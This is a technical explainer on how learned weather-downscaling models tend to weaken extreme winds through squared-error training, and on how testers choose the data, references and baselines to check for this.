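# Whether learned weather-downscaling models reproduce extreme winds or smooth them out, and how to test for it

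## What weather-downscaling models do and what counts as an extreme wind

Weather downscaling produces a fine-resolution weather field from a coarse one. Global climate models, and many newer machine-learning forecasting systems, divide the atmosphere into cells roughly 25 to 100 km wide and store a single value of each quantity per cell, such as one temperature, one eastward wind and one northward wind. A downscaling model, or downscaler, converts such a field into one for the same region and time with cells a few kilometres wide. Meteorologists have long done this with regional physics models or simple statistical relations. Neural networks came into wide use alongside these methods after about 2015, as Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) recount in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*, and they need a small fraction of the computation of a physics model. Strong winds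 are difficult for them because the coarse field usually lacks the strongest winds. A network can also have a good average score and still produce a storm that is too weak.

### Why coarse grids miss the strongest winds

Much of the coarse data in this field comes from ERA5, a global reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's fact sheet *Reanalysis* (2023) defines a reanalysis as a blend of observations with past short-range forecasts, rerun with a modern forecasting model. The blending fills the gaps between weather stations, ships and satellites, so every grid cell has a value for every hour. Hersbach (2017), in *ERA5*, explains that ECMWF runs the model on a coarser grid than it uses for daily forecasts so that it can cover many decades. ERA5's cells are about 31 km wide.

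A grid needs several cells to represent a feature properly, and the strongest winds occur in narrow features. In a tropical cyclone, they occur in the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye. That ring is on average less than 100 km from the storm's centre, so a 25 km grid resolves it only in part and makes the storm too wide and too weak. Tobias-Tarsh, Jung and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of North Atlantic Tropical Cyclones in a Convection-Permitting Regional Climate Simulation* that ERA5 contains no North Atlantic hurricane above Category 2 on the five-step Saffir–Simpson scale, while a 4 km physics model that took its boundary conditions from ERA5 reproduced the upper end of the observed intensities. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Global kilometre-scale tropical cyclone inner-core vector winds from sparse scalar CYGNSS observations* that ERA5's peak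 cyclone winds average about 61 per cent of the best-track values, which agencies estimate after a storm from all available observations.

*On the Realism of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (Baker, 2024) notes that refining the grid from cells of about 1° (some 110 km) to 0.25° makes simulated cyclones more realistic but leaves their intensity well below observations. Machine-learning forecasts can also make cyclones too weak. *3DTCR* (2026) compares models of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023. Both the ERA5 reanalysis and FuXi, a global machine-learning forecast model, show a broad, weak ring of wind, while a 3 km physics model shows a tight, lopsided eyewall.

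Coarse models also miss strong winds caused by mountains. Downslope winds form when air crosses a ridge and rushes down the sheltered side. *Long-term foehn reconstruction combining unsupervised and supervised learning* (2024) lists regional names for them, including foehn in the Alps, Bora in Croatia, Chinook in the Rockies and Santa Ana in southern California. These winds depend on particular gaps and slopes, which a coarse model lacks because it averages the terrain within each cell, turning ridge and valley into one gentle rise. ERA5 therefore underestimates wind in high, rugged terrain. On some low-lying coasts of England, however, it overestimates wind, which *Geographic variability in reanalysis wind speed biases* (2025) attributes partly to cells that mix land with the windier sea.

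By convention, a gust is the highest value of a three-second running average of wind speed, which is too brief and too small in scale for a model with kilometre-wide cells to resolve. Forecasting centres instead estimate gusts afterwards from the model's smoother wind. *Parametrization of convective gusts* (Bechtold and Bidlot, 2009) describes the ECMWF scheme, which starts from the wind 10 metres above ground and adds a term for turbulence near the surface. Where the model has deep thunderstorms, the scheme also adds 0.6 times the amount by which the wind at the 850 hPa pressure level (about 1.5 km up) exceeds the wind at 950 hPa (about 500 m up). The correction can be large. During a storm on 24 January 2009, a station in Toulouse recorded gusts of 28 to 40 m/s while the mean wind was near 12 m/s.

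### How a downscaler adds detail

The older method, dynamical downscaling, runs a regional physics model with fine cells over a limited area, using the coarse model's weather at the area's edges. This works, but it takes a great deal of computing. A learned downscaler replaces the regional model with a neural network trained on many pairs of coarse and fine fields for the same times.

*Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2024) presents CorrDiff, a downscaling model built for Taiwan. Its coarse input is a patch of ERA5 at 25 km, with 36 × 36 points and 12 quantities at each, including winds and temperatures at two heights and the total water vapour overhead. Its fine target is a patch of 448 × 448 points at 2 km with four quantities: temperature, the two components of the 10-metre wind, and radar reflectivity, a stand-in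 for rain. Taiwan's weather agency produced the target with its regional physics model, which also uses radar observations. The network must produce about 155 output points for each input point. At midnight UTC on 3 September 2023, during Typhoon Haikui, wind speeds peaked near 27 m/s in the ERA5 field but reached 50 m/s in the 2 km target.

Some of the missing detail is predictable. Mountains and coastlines are fixed, so a network that receives a fine map of them can learn how a given large-scale flow bends around a given ridge. But the exact position of a thunderstorm, or of the strongest winds in an eyewall, may have left no trace in the coarse field, and many different fine fields are then compatible with the same input. Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, conclude that downscaling has no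 single correct answer. The proper target is the probability distribution p(y | x) of fine fields y given the coarse field x.

Regression and generative networks treat that distribution differently. A regression model returns one fine field for each input and is trained to minimise an average error, such as squared error. With squared error, the best output is the conditional mean, the average of all fine fields compatible with x. This average is smoother than any one of those fields, which is why strong winds weaken. A generative model draws samples from the distribution. The common kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the coarse field. Different starting noise gives a different, equally plausible fine field.

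A set of such fields for the same time is an ensemble, and each field is a member. Forecasters also use the word for a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues combine the two by running their downscaler on each member of a coarse ensemble forecast, so the spread of the results covers uncertainty about both the large-scale weather and the fine detail. CorrDiff combines the two families of network. A regression network estimates the conditional mean, and a diffusion model generates the residual, which is added to the mean to give a realistic field.

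The reference is the data used to judge a downscaler. It is often the same kind of fine field as the training target, from a period that the developers kept out of training, but sometimes consists of weather station measurements. A fine field from a physics model is itself an estimate of the wind, so a downscaler that matches it closely can share its errors.

### Downscalers and forecast emulators

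An emulator is a neural network that imitates the output of a physics-based weather model or analysis. A forecast emulator uses the present state of the atmosphere to compute the state a few hours later, then repeats the process from that result. Twenty steps of six hours make a five-day forecast. A downscaler's input and output describe the same moment, but the output is on a finer grid.

Errors therefore arise differently in emulators and downscalers. An emulator's errors feed into its next step and can grow with each step. A downscaler's error at noon does not affect its field for six o'clock, but it inherits the errors in its input. If the coarse forecast has put a cyclone 200 km off course, the fine cyclone will normally be off course too. Most downscalers also process each time separately, so nothing forces the fine detail at noon to develop smoothly into the detail at one o'clock.

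Grid size does not show whether a model is a downscaler or a forecast emulator. *Varda-single-1.0* (Pennino, Zanetta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system developed by MeteoSwiss staff, Varda-single, with 1 km cells over Switzerland and its surroundings and 31 km cells elsewhere. It is a forecast emulator because it advances the weather in six-hour steps out to 120 hours. A companion network fills in the hours between steps. Its developers call that network a temporal downscaler, but it adds detail only in time and leaves the spatial grid unchanged.

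Many systems run a coarse weather emulator and then a downscaler. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, HiRO-ACEv2, from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners. Its emulator steps a 100 km global atmosphere forward six hours at a time, and a separately trained diffusion model, HiROv2, refines the result to about 3 km, turning each coarse cell into 1,024 fine ones (32 × 32). The emulator produces a year of coarse weather in under five minutes, but refining that year for the whole globe takes about 2.75 days on a single graphics processor, so users can save time by refining only the regions and dates of interest. ECMWF's *Flow matching for spatio-temporal downscaling with Anemoi* (2026) describes a downscaler that the centre attached to an independently trained forecast emulator without further tuning. When such a system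 produces winds that are too weak, either model may be the cause. Testers separate the two causes by running the downscaler on a coarsened copy of the reference or on a real forecast.

Climate scientists use "emulator" more broadly. Rampal and colleagues, writing for the international body that coordinates regional climate projections, apply "RCM emulator" to any network trained on the output of a regional climate model (RCM). In their terms, a "static" emulator maps a coarse field to a fine one at the same time step, which makes it a downscaler in the sense above. A "dynamic" emulator is a forecast emulator that steps a regional atmosphere forward in time.

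### What counts as an extreme wind

There is no agreed speed at which a wind counts as extreme. *Diffusion posterior sampling enables zero shot kilometre scale wind forecasting* (2026) counts a strong-wind event only when the wind reaches at least 12 m/s at three or more stations, which yields 13 events in the first three months of 2025. Kwa and colleagues measure the energy of tropical cyclones only over the area where the wind exceeds 18 m/s, the level of a tropical storm. Hurricane force begins at about 33 m/s. A claim that a model "captures extreme winds" is hard to assess without knowing which threshold it refers to and whether it concerns the 10-metre wind or gusts. CorrDiff and HiROv2 produce the 10-metre wind and not the gust, so a warning service's gust threshold does not apply to their output.

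Defining extreme winds by percentile avoids having to choose a fixed speed. The 99th percentile is the speed that 99 per cent of the values in a set do not exceed. Hourly winds at one place are above their 99th percentile for about 88 hours a year and above their 99.9th for about nine. The tail of the distribution is its rare high end, such as all speeds above the 99th percentile.

Which winds count as extreme depends on which values are pooled. Kwa and colleagues pool every fine-grid cell between 65° south and 65° north over a whole year and examine the distribution up to its 99.9999th percentile, which one value in a million exceeds. Their grid has about 48 million cells in that band, so on average about 48 exceed that percentile at any moment, and a few violent storms probably account for most of them. A good match at that level is little evidence about an Alpine valley, where a wind that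 could take off roofs may be well below the global 99.9999th percentile.

The usual overall score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Take the difference between forecast f and reference o at each of N points, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ]

Rare events can have little effect on RMSE, even though squaring makes a large miss count for more than several small ones. Suppose that 99 of 100 values are ordinary and one is a storm. A model that errs by 1 m/s on every ordinary value and puts the storm 10 m/s too low has an RMSE of 1.41 m/s. A model that errs by 1.5 m/s on every ordinary value and gets the storm exactly right has a higher, and so worse, RMSE of 1.49 m/s.

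### How often, and where and when

A model that gets strong winds right produces winds above a given speed as often as they should occur, and puts them in the right storm, at the right place and time. To check frequency, one pools all the values from the model and all those from the reference, ignoring where and when each occurred, and compares the two distributions. Checking placement requires comparing the fields point by point or event by event.

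A model can get the frequency of extreme winds right but the timing of storms wrong, or the reverse. For example, shuffling the dates in a year of reference fields leaves every percentile exact but puts practically every storm on the wrong day. Keeping the dates in order but weakening each storm's peak by a fifth leaves each storm in the right place but makes winds above a high threshold too rare.

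Kwa and colleagues test both the frequency and the placement of extreme winds. To test frequency, they compare the year-long distributions. To test placement, they generate eight versions of each of 72 tropical cyclones from the test year and compare each version's peak wind with that of the matching storm in the reference. They also test both for the Bora, using ten years of wind speeds and directions at the Croatian town of Senj for frequency and a map of one event for placement. Mardani and colleagues examine individual typhoons and fronts because aggregate scores can hide spatially incoherent fields.

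A generative model should be tested on whether its ensemble gives sensible probabilities for where the peak wind occurs. No single member should be expected to put the peak in exactly the right grid cell, because the coarse input may not determine the location. In a climate projection, a simulated storm in 2070 has no observed counterpart, so the model can be right or wrong only about the frequency and character of such storms, not the day on which each one occurs.

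Different users need different answers. A warning service such as MeteoSwiss has to identify the valley and the hour, and grid operators who balance wind power also need the timing. Planners of wind farms care more about the long-run distribution, because a turbine's output does not rise in proportion to wind speed. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that coarse data can overstate generation by 20 to 30 per cent in Alpine valleys where cold air drains downhill. Estimates of hurricane risk, from storm surge to the load on buildings, depend on how often rare peaks occur. Small errors in peak speed lead to larger errors in load, because the force of wind on an obstacle grows with the square of its speed. A peak estimated at 61 per cent of its true speed implies only about 37 per cent of the true force.

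## Why training on squared error weakens strong winds

Training on squared error pushes a regression model towards the conditional mean. When the coarse field doesn't determine a feature's position, the mean averages over the possible positions and flattens the feature. Many of the strongest winds occur in such features, so even a model that uses all the information in its input can predict peak winds that are too low.

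### The forecast with the least squared error

Take one fine grid cell and one coarse field x. Many values of the wind Y in that cell are compatible with x, and they have a mean μ and a variance Var(Y). A regression model must give a single number f. To find the best one, write Y − f as (Y − μ) + (μ − f), square the sum and average over all the values that Y can take. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ averages to zero, which leaves

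E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (f − μ)²

where E stands for the average. The choice of f has no influence on the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals μ. The same holds in every cell, so the best field is the conditional mean.

This argument applies whatever the network's design. A larger network, or one trained on more data, gets closer to the smooth field μ.

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) show how minimizing squared error affects image restoration. They built a picture from 100 small squares, each holding a handwritten digit or nothing, added noise, and computed the reconstruction with the least squared error. The originals were only black and white, but the reconstructions were blurred, because an average of valid images need not be a valid image.

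### Ten cells and one band of strong wind

A small example shows the same thing for wind. In a row of ten fine grid cells, the wind is 30 m/s in a band two cells wide and 10 m/s elsewhere. The coarse input shows that the band exists, but the band is equally likely to be at cells 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 or 8–9. It is in fact at cells 4–5.

Forecast S is the conditional mean. In each of cells 2 to 9, the wind has a one-in-four chance of being 30 m/s and is otherwise 10 m/s, so the mean is 15 m/s. The band never reaches cells 1 and 10, where the mean is 10 m/s. Forecast D has a sharp band of the right strength and width but puts it at cells 6–7. Ensemble E has four members, one for each possible position of the band, so one member matches the truth exactly. The average of all four is S.

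| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | RMSE (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| S | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 7.7 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.6 |

S is 15 m/s too low in the two cells of the band and 5 m/s too high in six others. Its squared errors add up to 600, or 60 per cell, which gives an RMSE of 7.7 m/s. D is wrong by 20 m/s in four cells, so its squared errors add up to 1,600, or 160 per cell, and its RMSE is 12.6 m/s. S has a much lower RMSE, even though its highest wind is half the true peak and its plateau of 15 m/s across eight cells is a pattern that never occurs.

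D does badly because squared error counts its error twice, once for missing the band at cells 4–5 and again for the false band at cells 6–7. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of 10 m/s in every cell is penalized only for the miss. Its RMSE is 8.9, so it too beats D. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, by Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) at Canada's environment ministry, points out that for physics models the double penalty mainly makes forecasts harder to score. A physics model's equations produce sharp storms regardless of how its forecasts are scored. When a network trains on squared error, the double penalty affects the forecast itself.

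S is the best forecast for someone who wants the expected wind in cell 5 and whose losses grow with the square of the error. But few uses of wind forecasts work that way. The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. The cube of 15 is 3,375, while the average of the cubes over the four possible positions is 7,500. A planner who cubed the winds in S would estimate less than half of the expected power in cells 2 to 9, even though S has the average wind speed exactly right.

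A perfect generative model would instead pick one of the four positions at random. A quarter of the time the pick is exactly right, and otherwise its mean squared error is 160, as for D. The average is 120, twice the error of S. The error doubles because the truth and the random draw are independent samples from the same distribution. Each has an expected squared distance of 60 from the mean, and the expected squared distance between them is the sum. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) gives the general result that if D* is the least possible squared error, a draw from the true distribution has an error of 2D*. A single field from a perfect generative downscaler will therefore have an RMSE about 41 per cent higher than that of a perfect regression model (a factor of √2), so a ranking by RMSE puts the smoother regression model first.

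### The best standard deviation equals the correlation

Subich and colleagues give a formula for how much a forecast should shrink to minimise its squared error. Let the truth Y have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let the forecast X also have a mean of zero, with standard deviation σ and correlation r with the truth. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − Y)²] = σ² + 1 − 2σr

With r fixed, the slope of this expression in σ is 2σ − 2r, which is zero at σ = r. Squared error is therefore smallest, at 1 − r², when the forecast's standard deviation is r times the true one. Only a perfect forecast, with r = 1, should vary as much as the truth.

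When the correlation r is 0.6, the forecast with the lowest squared error has 0.6 of the true standard deviation, and so 36 per cent of the true variance. Its mean squared error is 0.64 of the true variance, compared with 0.80 for a forecast with the same correlation and the full standard deviation. Reducing the amplitude therefore cuts the squared error by a fifth, although it does not improve the prediction of where the wind is strong.

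The ten-cell example follows the same rule. The true winds have a mean of 14 m/s and a standard deviation of 8 m/s across the row. S has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 2 m/s, a quarter of the true one, and its correlation with the truth is 0.25. It keeps one sixteenth of the variance, 4 out of 64, and the missing 60 equals its mean squared error. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that the variance missing from the best squared-error forecast equals the variance that the input leaves unpredictable.

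### The same rule at each wavelength

A weather field is a sum of waves of many lengths, and the coarse input determines the long ones far better than the short ones. Subich and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each wavelength separately. The power spectrum P_k is the variance of a field at wavenumber k, the number of waves that fit around the globe, so wavenumber 100 means waves about 400 km long. The coherence C_k is the correlation between forecast and truth at that wavenumber. Because waves of different lengths contribute to the squared error independently, the total splits into a sum:

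MSE = Σ_k [ P_k(X) + P_k(Y) − 2 √(P_k(X) P_k(Y)) · C_k ]

MSE is the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE. Each term has the same form as the single-variable formula, so each is least when

√( P_k(X) / P_k(Y) ) = C_k

The left side is the amplitude ratio, the strength of the forecast's waves relative to the true ones. A network that minimises squared error keeps the long waves at nearly full strength, because their coherence is close to 1, and almost completely removes short waves whose position it cannot determine. A narrow band of strong wind forms where the crests of waves of all lengths line up, so removing the short waves makes the band wider and lowers its peak.

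The rule also gives the displacement at which squared error favours removing a feature. Suppose a downscaler's waves are 10 km out of place, equally often in either direction. The coherence of a wave of length L displaced by a distance d is cos(2πd/L). Waves 200 km long then have a coherence of 0.95, so the best forecast keeps them almost unchanged. Waves 60 km long have a coherence of 0.5, so the best forecast halves them. At 40 km the coherence is zero, and the best forecast has no such waves. An error of 10 km therefore matters little for tracking a large storm, but it is enough to erase structure on the scale of an eyewall.

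Garg and colleagues give the mean squared error of a full-strength wave with amplitude A and wavelength L, displaced by a distance d, as A²[1 − cos(2πd/L)]. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, which is smaller once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. They give a looser threshold of about half a wavelength. For waves of equal amplitude, a 50 km displacement produces well over a thousand times more error at a wavelength of 200 km than at 8,000 km. This is why the double penalty gets worse as grids get finer and resolve shorter waves. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025), which presents the kilometre-scale forecast emulator Bris, also finds that squared error causes significant smoothing at high resolution.

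Subich and colleagues observed this rule while training a 1° version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global forecast emulator. They tracked temperature about 1.5 km up, at wavenumber 100. The network started with random output, but after a rapid adjustment its amplitude ratio and coherence stayed close together for the rest of training. It smoothed these waves heavily at first, then restored part of their strength as it slowly learned to predict them. Later training extended the forecasts from one six-hour step to twelve, or three days, and smoothing increased at the longer lead times, where coherence is lower. A network evidently learns to smooth much faster than it learns to predict, so at any stage of training the strength of its fine detail roughly matches its skill at that scale.

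That record covers one variable at one wavelength in one model, but Garg and colleagues ran ten global emulators from 30 starting dates spread over the four seasons. By the fifth day, all seven models that they class as trained on squared error had lost variance at short wavelengths. The seven had less than half of the true variance in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface at wavelengths below about 500 km on day 5, and below about 1,300 km on day 15. They include graph networks, transformers and a model that works directly on spherical waves, so a shared flaw in network design is an unlikely cause. The other three emulators, one diffusion model and two trained on a score for probability forecasts, kept their variance at short wavelengths.

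A downscaler weakens strong winds because the coarse grid leaves out detail, since it has no lead time over which uncertainty can grow. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Meteorological Downscaling* (2026) tests variants of CorrDiff on data from 2020. A plain regression network produced far too little variance in 10-metre wind and too few high wind speeds. CorrDiff, which adds a diffusion model to such a network, restored the variance but slightly overshot it at some of the longer wavelengths.

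### What is lost when a model averages wind components

Developers usually apply squared error separately to the eastward wind component u and the northward component v. This weakens the predicted wind where its direction is uncertain, even if its speed is known. Suppose the wind at some point is certain to be 20 m/s but is equally likely to come from the west (u = 20, v = 0) or the south (u = 0, v = 20). The expected squared error is lowest when the model predicts the mean of each component, u = 10 and v = 10, which is a south-westerly wind of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 m/s. This prediction is almost 30 per cent too slow, and its direction is wrong in both cases.

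The speed of the mean wind is 17.3 m/s if the two directions are 60° apart and zero if they are opposite. Winds on opposite sides of a cyclone's centre blow in opposite directions, so for a cell close to the centre, the two possible winds largely cancel in the conditional mean unless the coarse field shows which side the cell is on.

If a forecast wind points an angle δ away from the true wind of speed s, the squared error is smallest when the forecast speed is s · cos δ. This is the rule from Subich and colleagues, with cos δ in place of the correlation. A network can therefore compensate for errors in direction by lowering the wind speed, as Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) point out in *FastNet*, which presents a global emulator from the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. They responded by scoring speed and direction separately, one of several changes to the loss that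 restore some of the lost strength.

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global forecast models, shows a clear sign of the same mechanism. GraphCast's wind speeds were consistently too low, and more so at longer lead times, but neither u nor v showed such a bias on its own. Averaging would produce this pattern because it leaves the long-run mean of each component unchanged but lowers the speed computed from them. Checking only u and v for bias would therefore miss the problem.

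Pangu-Weather, another global emulator in the benchmark, did not have the low bias, and *WeatherBench 2* does not explain why. Differences in training may be the reason. Pangu-Weather uses separate networks for steps of 6 and 24 hours, while GraphCast's developers trained it over forecasts of up to three days, and a longer forecast has more possible outcomes to average over.

### Absolute error and rare storms

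Training instead on absolute error, the size of the difference without the square, penalizes large misses less severely but changes which forecast is best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error, while the median, the value the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, minimizes expected absolute error.

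The median can be worse than the mean for rare strong winds. In the ten-cell example, each cell has at most a one-in-four chance of 30 m/s, so the median is 10 m/s everywhere and the band disappears. That flat forecast has a mean absolute error of 4 m/s, against 6 for S and 8 for D. The median improves on the mean only where a strong wind is more likely than not. If, given the coarse input, cells 4–5 had a 60 per cent chance of containing the band, the median there would be 30 m/s and the mean 22.

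Gneiting simulates an asset whose daily value is usually small and occasionally large, much like wind in a place with few storms. One forecaster knows the process that generates the values and always predicts the true mean. Another predicts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the second has a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the first has a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61.

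Subich and colleagues tried absolute error on GraphCast as a check on their own corrected loss, which scores the amplitude of each wavelength separately from its coherence. At longer lead times the network became moderately sharper at wavelengths between 1,250 and 250 km, but it still smoothed the finest scales too much. This fits how a median behaves, since it restores features that are fairly predictable and flattens the others.

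Replacing squared error with another measure of the distance between forecast and truth does not reliably solve the problem. A theorem by Blau and Michaeli shows that when the input does not fully determine the answer, the best forecast under any such measure cannot be relied on to have the same distribution as real fields. A measure may work for one problem, but an arbitrarily small change in the problem can make it fail. The theorem also covers the loss of Subich and colleagues, which can give sharp fields with realistic amplitudes but cannot guarantee that 30 m/s winds occur as often as they should.

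Networks also underpredict strong winds because such winds are rare, a cause separate from the averaging effect. The training loss, like RMSE, is a mean over all cells and dates, so a network can lower it as much by slightly reducing its errors in ordinary conditions as by correcting every storm.

A grid cell with strong wind usually adds more to the squared error than one with light wind. *A comparative study of convolutional neural network models for wind field downscaling* (2020) notes that the squared error of a wind vector grows with the square of the wind speed, and that using absolute error only partly fixes this. A 10° error in the direction of a 30 m/s wind adds more to the squared error than reversing a 2 m/s breeze. This extra weight partly offsets the rarity of strong winds. But much of it comes from errors in direction, and a network can reduce that part of the loss by predicting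 lower speeds.

With unlimited data and a perfect network, the rarity of storms would not matter, because the best output for each coarse field would be the conditional mean for that field, however seldom it occurred. But real training sets contain few storms. *Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)* (Niu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a downscaler that turns 25 km ERA5 fields into a 9 km typhoon reanalysis, and tests the effect of leaving typhoons out of training. The team trained one regression network on data that included typhoons and another on data without them, then applied both to Typhoon Yagi on 6 September 2024, in a month kept out of training. The peak wind was 43.5 m/s in the reference and 25.5 m/s in ERA5. The network trained without typhoons reached 26.7 m/s, so it recovered about 1 m/s of the missing 18. The network trained with typhoons produced a stronger storm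 than ERA5, but the storm's structure was less faithful to the reference than in the diffusion version.

Storms stronger than any in the training data are even harder to reproduce. Garg and colleagues derive a bound by which emulators underestimate record-breaking events, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the event exceeds the old record. They tested this on heat waves and cold spells, so the size of the effect for wind is unknown.

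### Where terrain fixes the fine detail

If a ridge always held the band at cells 4–5, the conditional mean would be the true field, and training on squared error would not weaken the band. How much a regression model smooths the wind depends on how uncertain the fine-scale wind remains given the coarse field and the terrain, which varies from place to place.

Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues compare two contrasting regions using their ECMWF downscaler, which refines 100 km forecasts to 30 km. Over the Amazon, the coarse field provides little information about the fine-scale winds and temperatures. They write that a regression model tends to produce overly smooth fields there, while their diffusion model generates a variety of plausible ones. Over the Himalayas, the large-scale flow and the mountains determine most of the fine structure, and they report only a limited difference between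 the two approaches, even when they removed the terrain map from the input. They suggest that the network can infer the terrain from other quantities, such as the temperature near the ground. However, they don't show the regression fields for the Himalayas, and a 30 km grid cannot represent individual valleys. At 1 or 2 km, more of the wind in a mountain range may depend on details that cannot be determined from the coarse field.

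*IPSL-AID* (2026), which presents a downscaler for climate data, reports a case where wind is smoothed only slightly. The 99.5th percentile of the eastward 10-metre wind was 15.81 m/s in the reference, 15.72 m/s for a regression network and 15.80 m/s for a diffusion model. For rainfall, the same regression network's 99.5th percentile was 2.15 mm an hour, about 12 per cent below the reference value of 2.43. Rain falls in small patches that a coarse field places poorly, while most of the wind in that range evidently comes from broader features. But 15.8 m/s is below tropical-storm strength, so these figures are little evidence of how well the network reproduces hurricane winds.

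In the wind field for 20 September 2024, the regression network in Niu and colleagues' Shanghai downscaler added some of the wind detail that terrain causes over land. The field was still too smooth overall, especially over the ocean, where no terrain constrains the wind. Typhoons form and peak over the ocean, so a regression model can look convincing over mountains and still perform worst where the winds are strongest.

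## Choosing the data, the reference and the baselines

Anyone testing a downscaler has to choose the coarse input, the reference, the simpler methods to compare it with and the storms to keep out of training. Changing only the input can reverse the ranking of two models, and if the test period has too few storms, it may be impossible to tell how well they perform in the strongest winds.

### A coarsened reference or a real forecast

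In a perfect-prediction test, the tester averages the reference onto the coarse grid and uses the result as the downscaler's input. The large-scale weather is then exactly right, so any error comes from the downscaling. In a forecast-driven test, the input is a real forecast, so the output also contains that forecast's errors. Only this test shows users of a warning service what to expect, because they receive forecast-driven fields, but it cannot separate the forecast's errors from the downscaler's.

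In *HiRO-ACE*, Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on an earlier version of the Allen Institute's system, which refined only rainfall. For the 99.9999th percentile of rain in a held-out year, the downscaler reached 78 per cent of the 3 km physics model's value from coarsened reference fields and 73 per cent from the emulator's output. Comparing the two tests shows that most of the shortfall came from the downscaler, and that a better emulator could recover only about five points of it. For annual mean rain over the western United States, the perfect-prediction map was almost identical to the reference, so the full system's errors came mainly from the emulator.

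Many studies run neither test and instead pair ERA5 with fine fields from a different model, as Mardani and colleagues did for Taiwan. ERA5 is not a coarsened copy of such fields. *Climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching* (2026) reports that daily mean temperatures in ERA5 and in a Nordic gridded dataset differ by about 2 °C on average, even over the same 28 km cells. A downscaler trained on such pairs learns to correct ERA5's biases as well as add detail. Forcing its output to average back to the coarse input makes sense in a perfect-prediction test, but here it would preserve those biases.

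Schmidt and Ludwig (2024), in *Wind Power Assessment Based on Super-Resolution and Downscaling*, show how much the input matters for wind. They trained the same network designs on two tasks over Germany, using wind 100 metres above ground. One task was to recover ERA5 from a coarsened copy, and the other was to turn ERA5 into COSMO-REA6, a regional reanalysis with cells of about 6 km. Both tasks quadrupled the resolution. The table shows two of their four networks and a simple interpolation. Errors are in units of the scaled wind components, and the spectral error sums the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and true power spectra. Lower values are better for both measures.

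| Method | Coarsened ERA5: absolute error | Coarsened ERA5: spectral error | ERA5 to COSMO-REA6: absolute error | ERA5 to COSMO-REA6: spectral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.0045 | 0.108 | 0.0183 | 0.262 |
| Squared-error network | 0.0074 | 0.198 | 0.0173 | 0.537 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 0.0178 | 0.401 | 0.0229 | 0.465 |

On coarsened ERA5, the diffusion model had the lowest absolute error, and the squared-error network had the highest of the four networks. On the real pair of datasets, the squared-error network had the lowest error, but its fields were so smooth that even interpolation had a more realistic spectrum. A likely reason is that the missing detail is much more uncertain in the real pair, which favours smoothing.

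The method of coarsening matters too. Schmidt and Ludwig kept every fourth grid point and dropped the rest, which can leave a local peak in the input at full strength. An area average would have weakened it, as a real coarse model does. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 40 downscaling configurations for temperature and rain, uses area-preserving averages. It trains every model on coarsened fields from a regional physics model, to keep disagreements between global and regional models out of the comparison. Its protocol also includes a test on the global model's own fields. Running both tests on the same dates is the most informative design, because the difference between the scores then measures the coarse model's effect.

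### What each kind of reference can show

A fine-scale physics model provides a value for every cell and every hour, so a tester can compare maps, distributions and power spectra. It can also run for as many years as the budget allows. But agreement with it shows only that the downscaler reproduces the physics model's output. If the physics model's eyewalls are too wide, a downscaler with eyewalls of the right width will score worse than one that reproduces the error.

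A regional reanalysis such as COSMO-REA6 or CERRA, which covers Europe with 5.5 km cells, also has complete fields, and observations keep its storms close to the right place and time. It still relies on a model between observations, and its peak winds can be too weak, as ERA5's are.

Weather stations measure the wind directly, and they are independent of the training data if the reanalysis did not use them. But each station covers a single point, so even thousands of them cannot show whether a band of strong wind has the right width. Few stations stand on exposed ridges or in the open sea. Nearby buildings and trees also affect the readings in ways that kilometre-scale fields do not represent.

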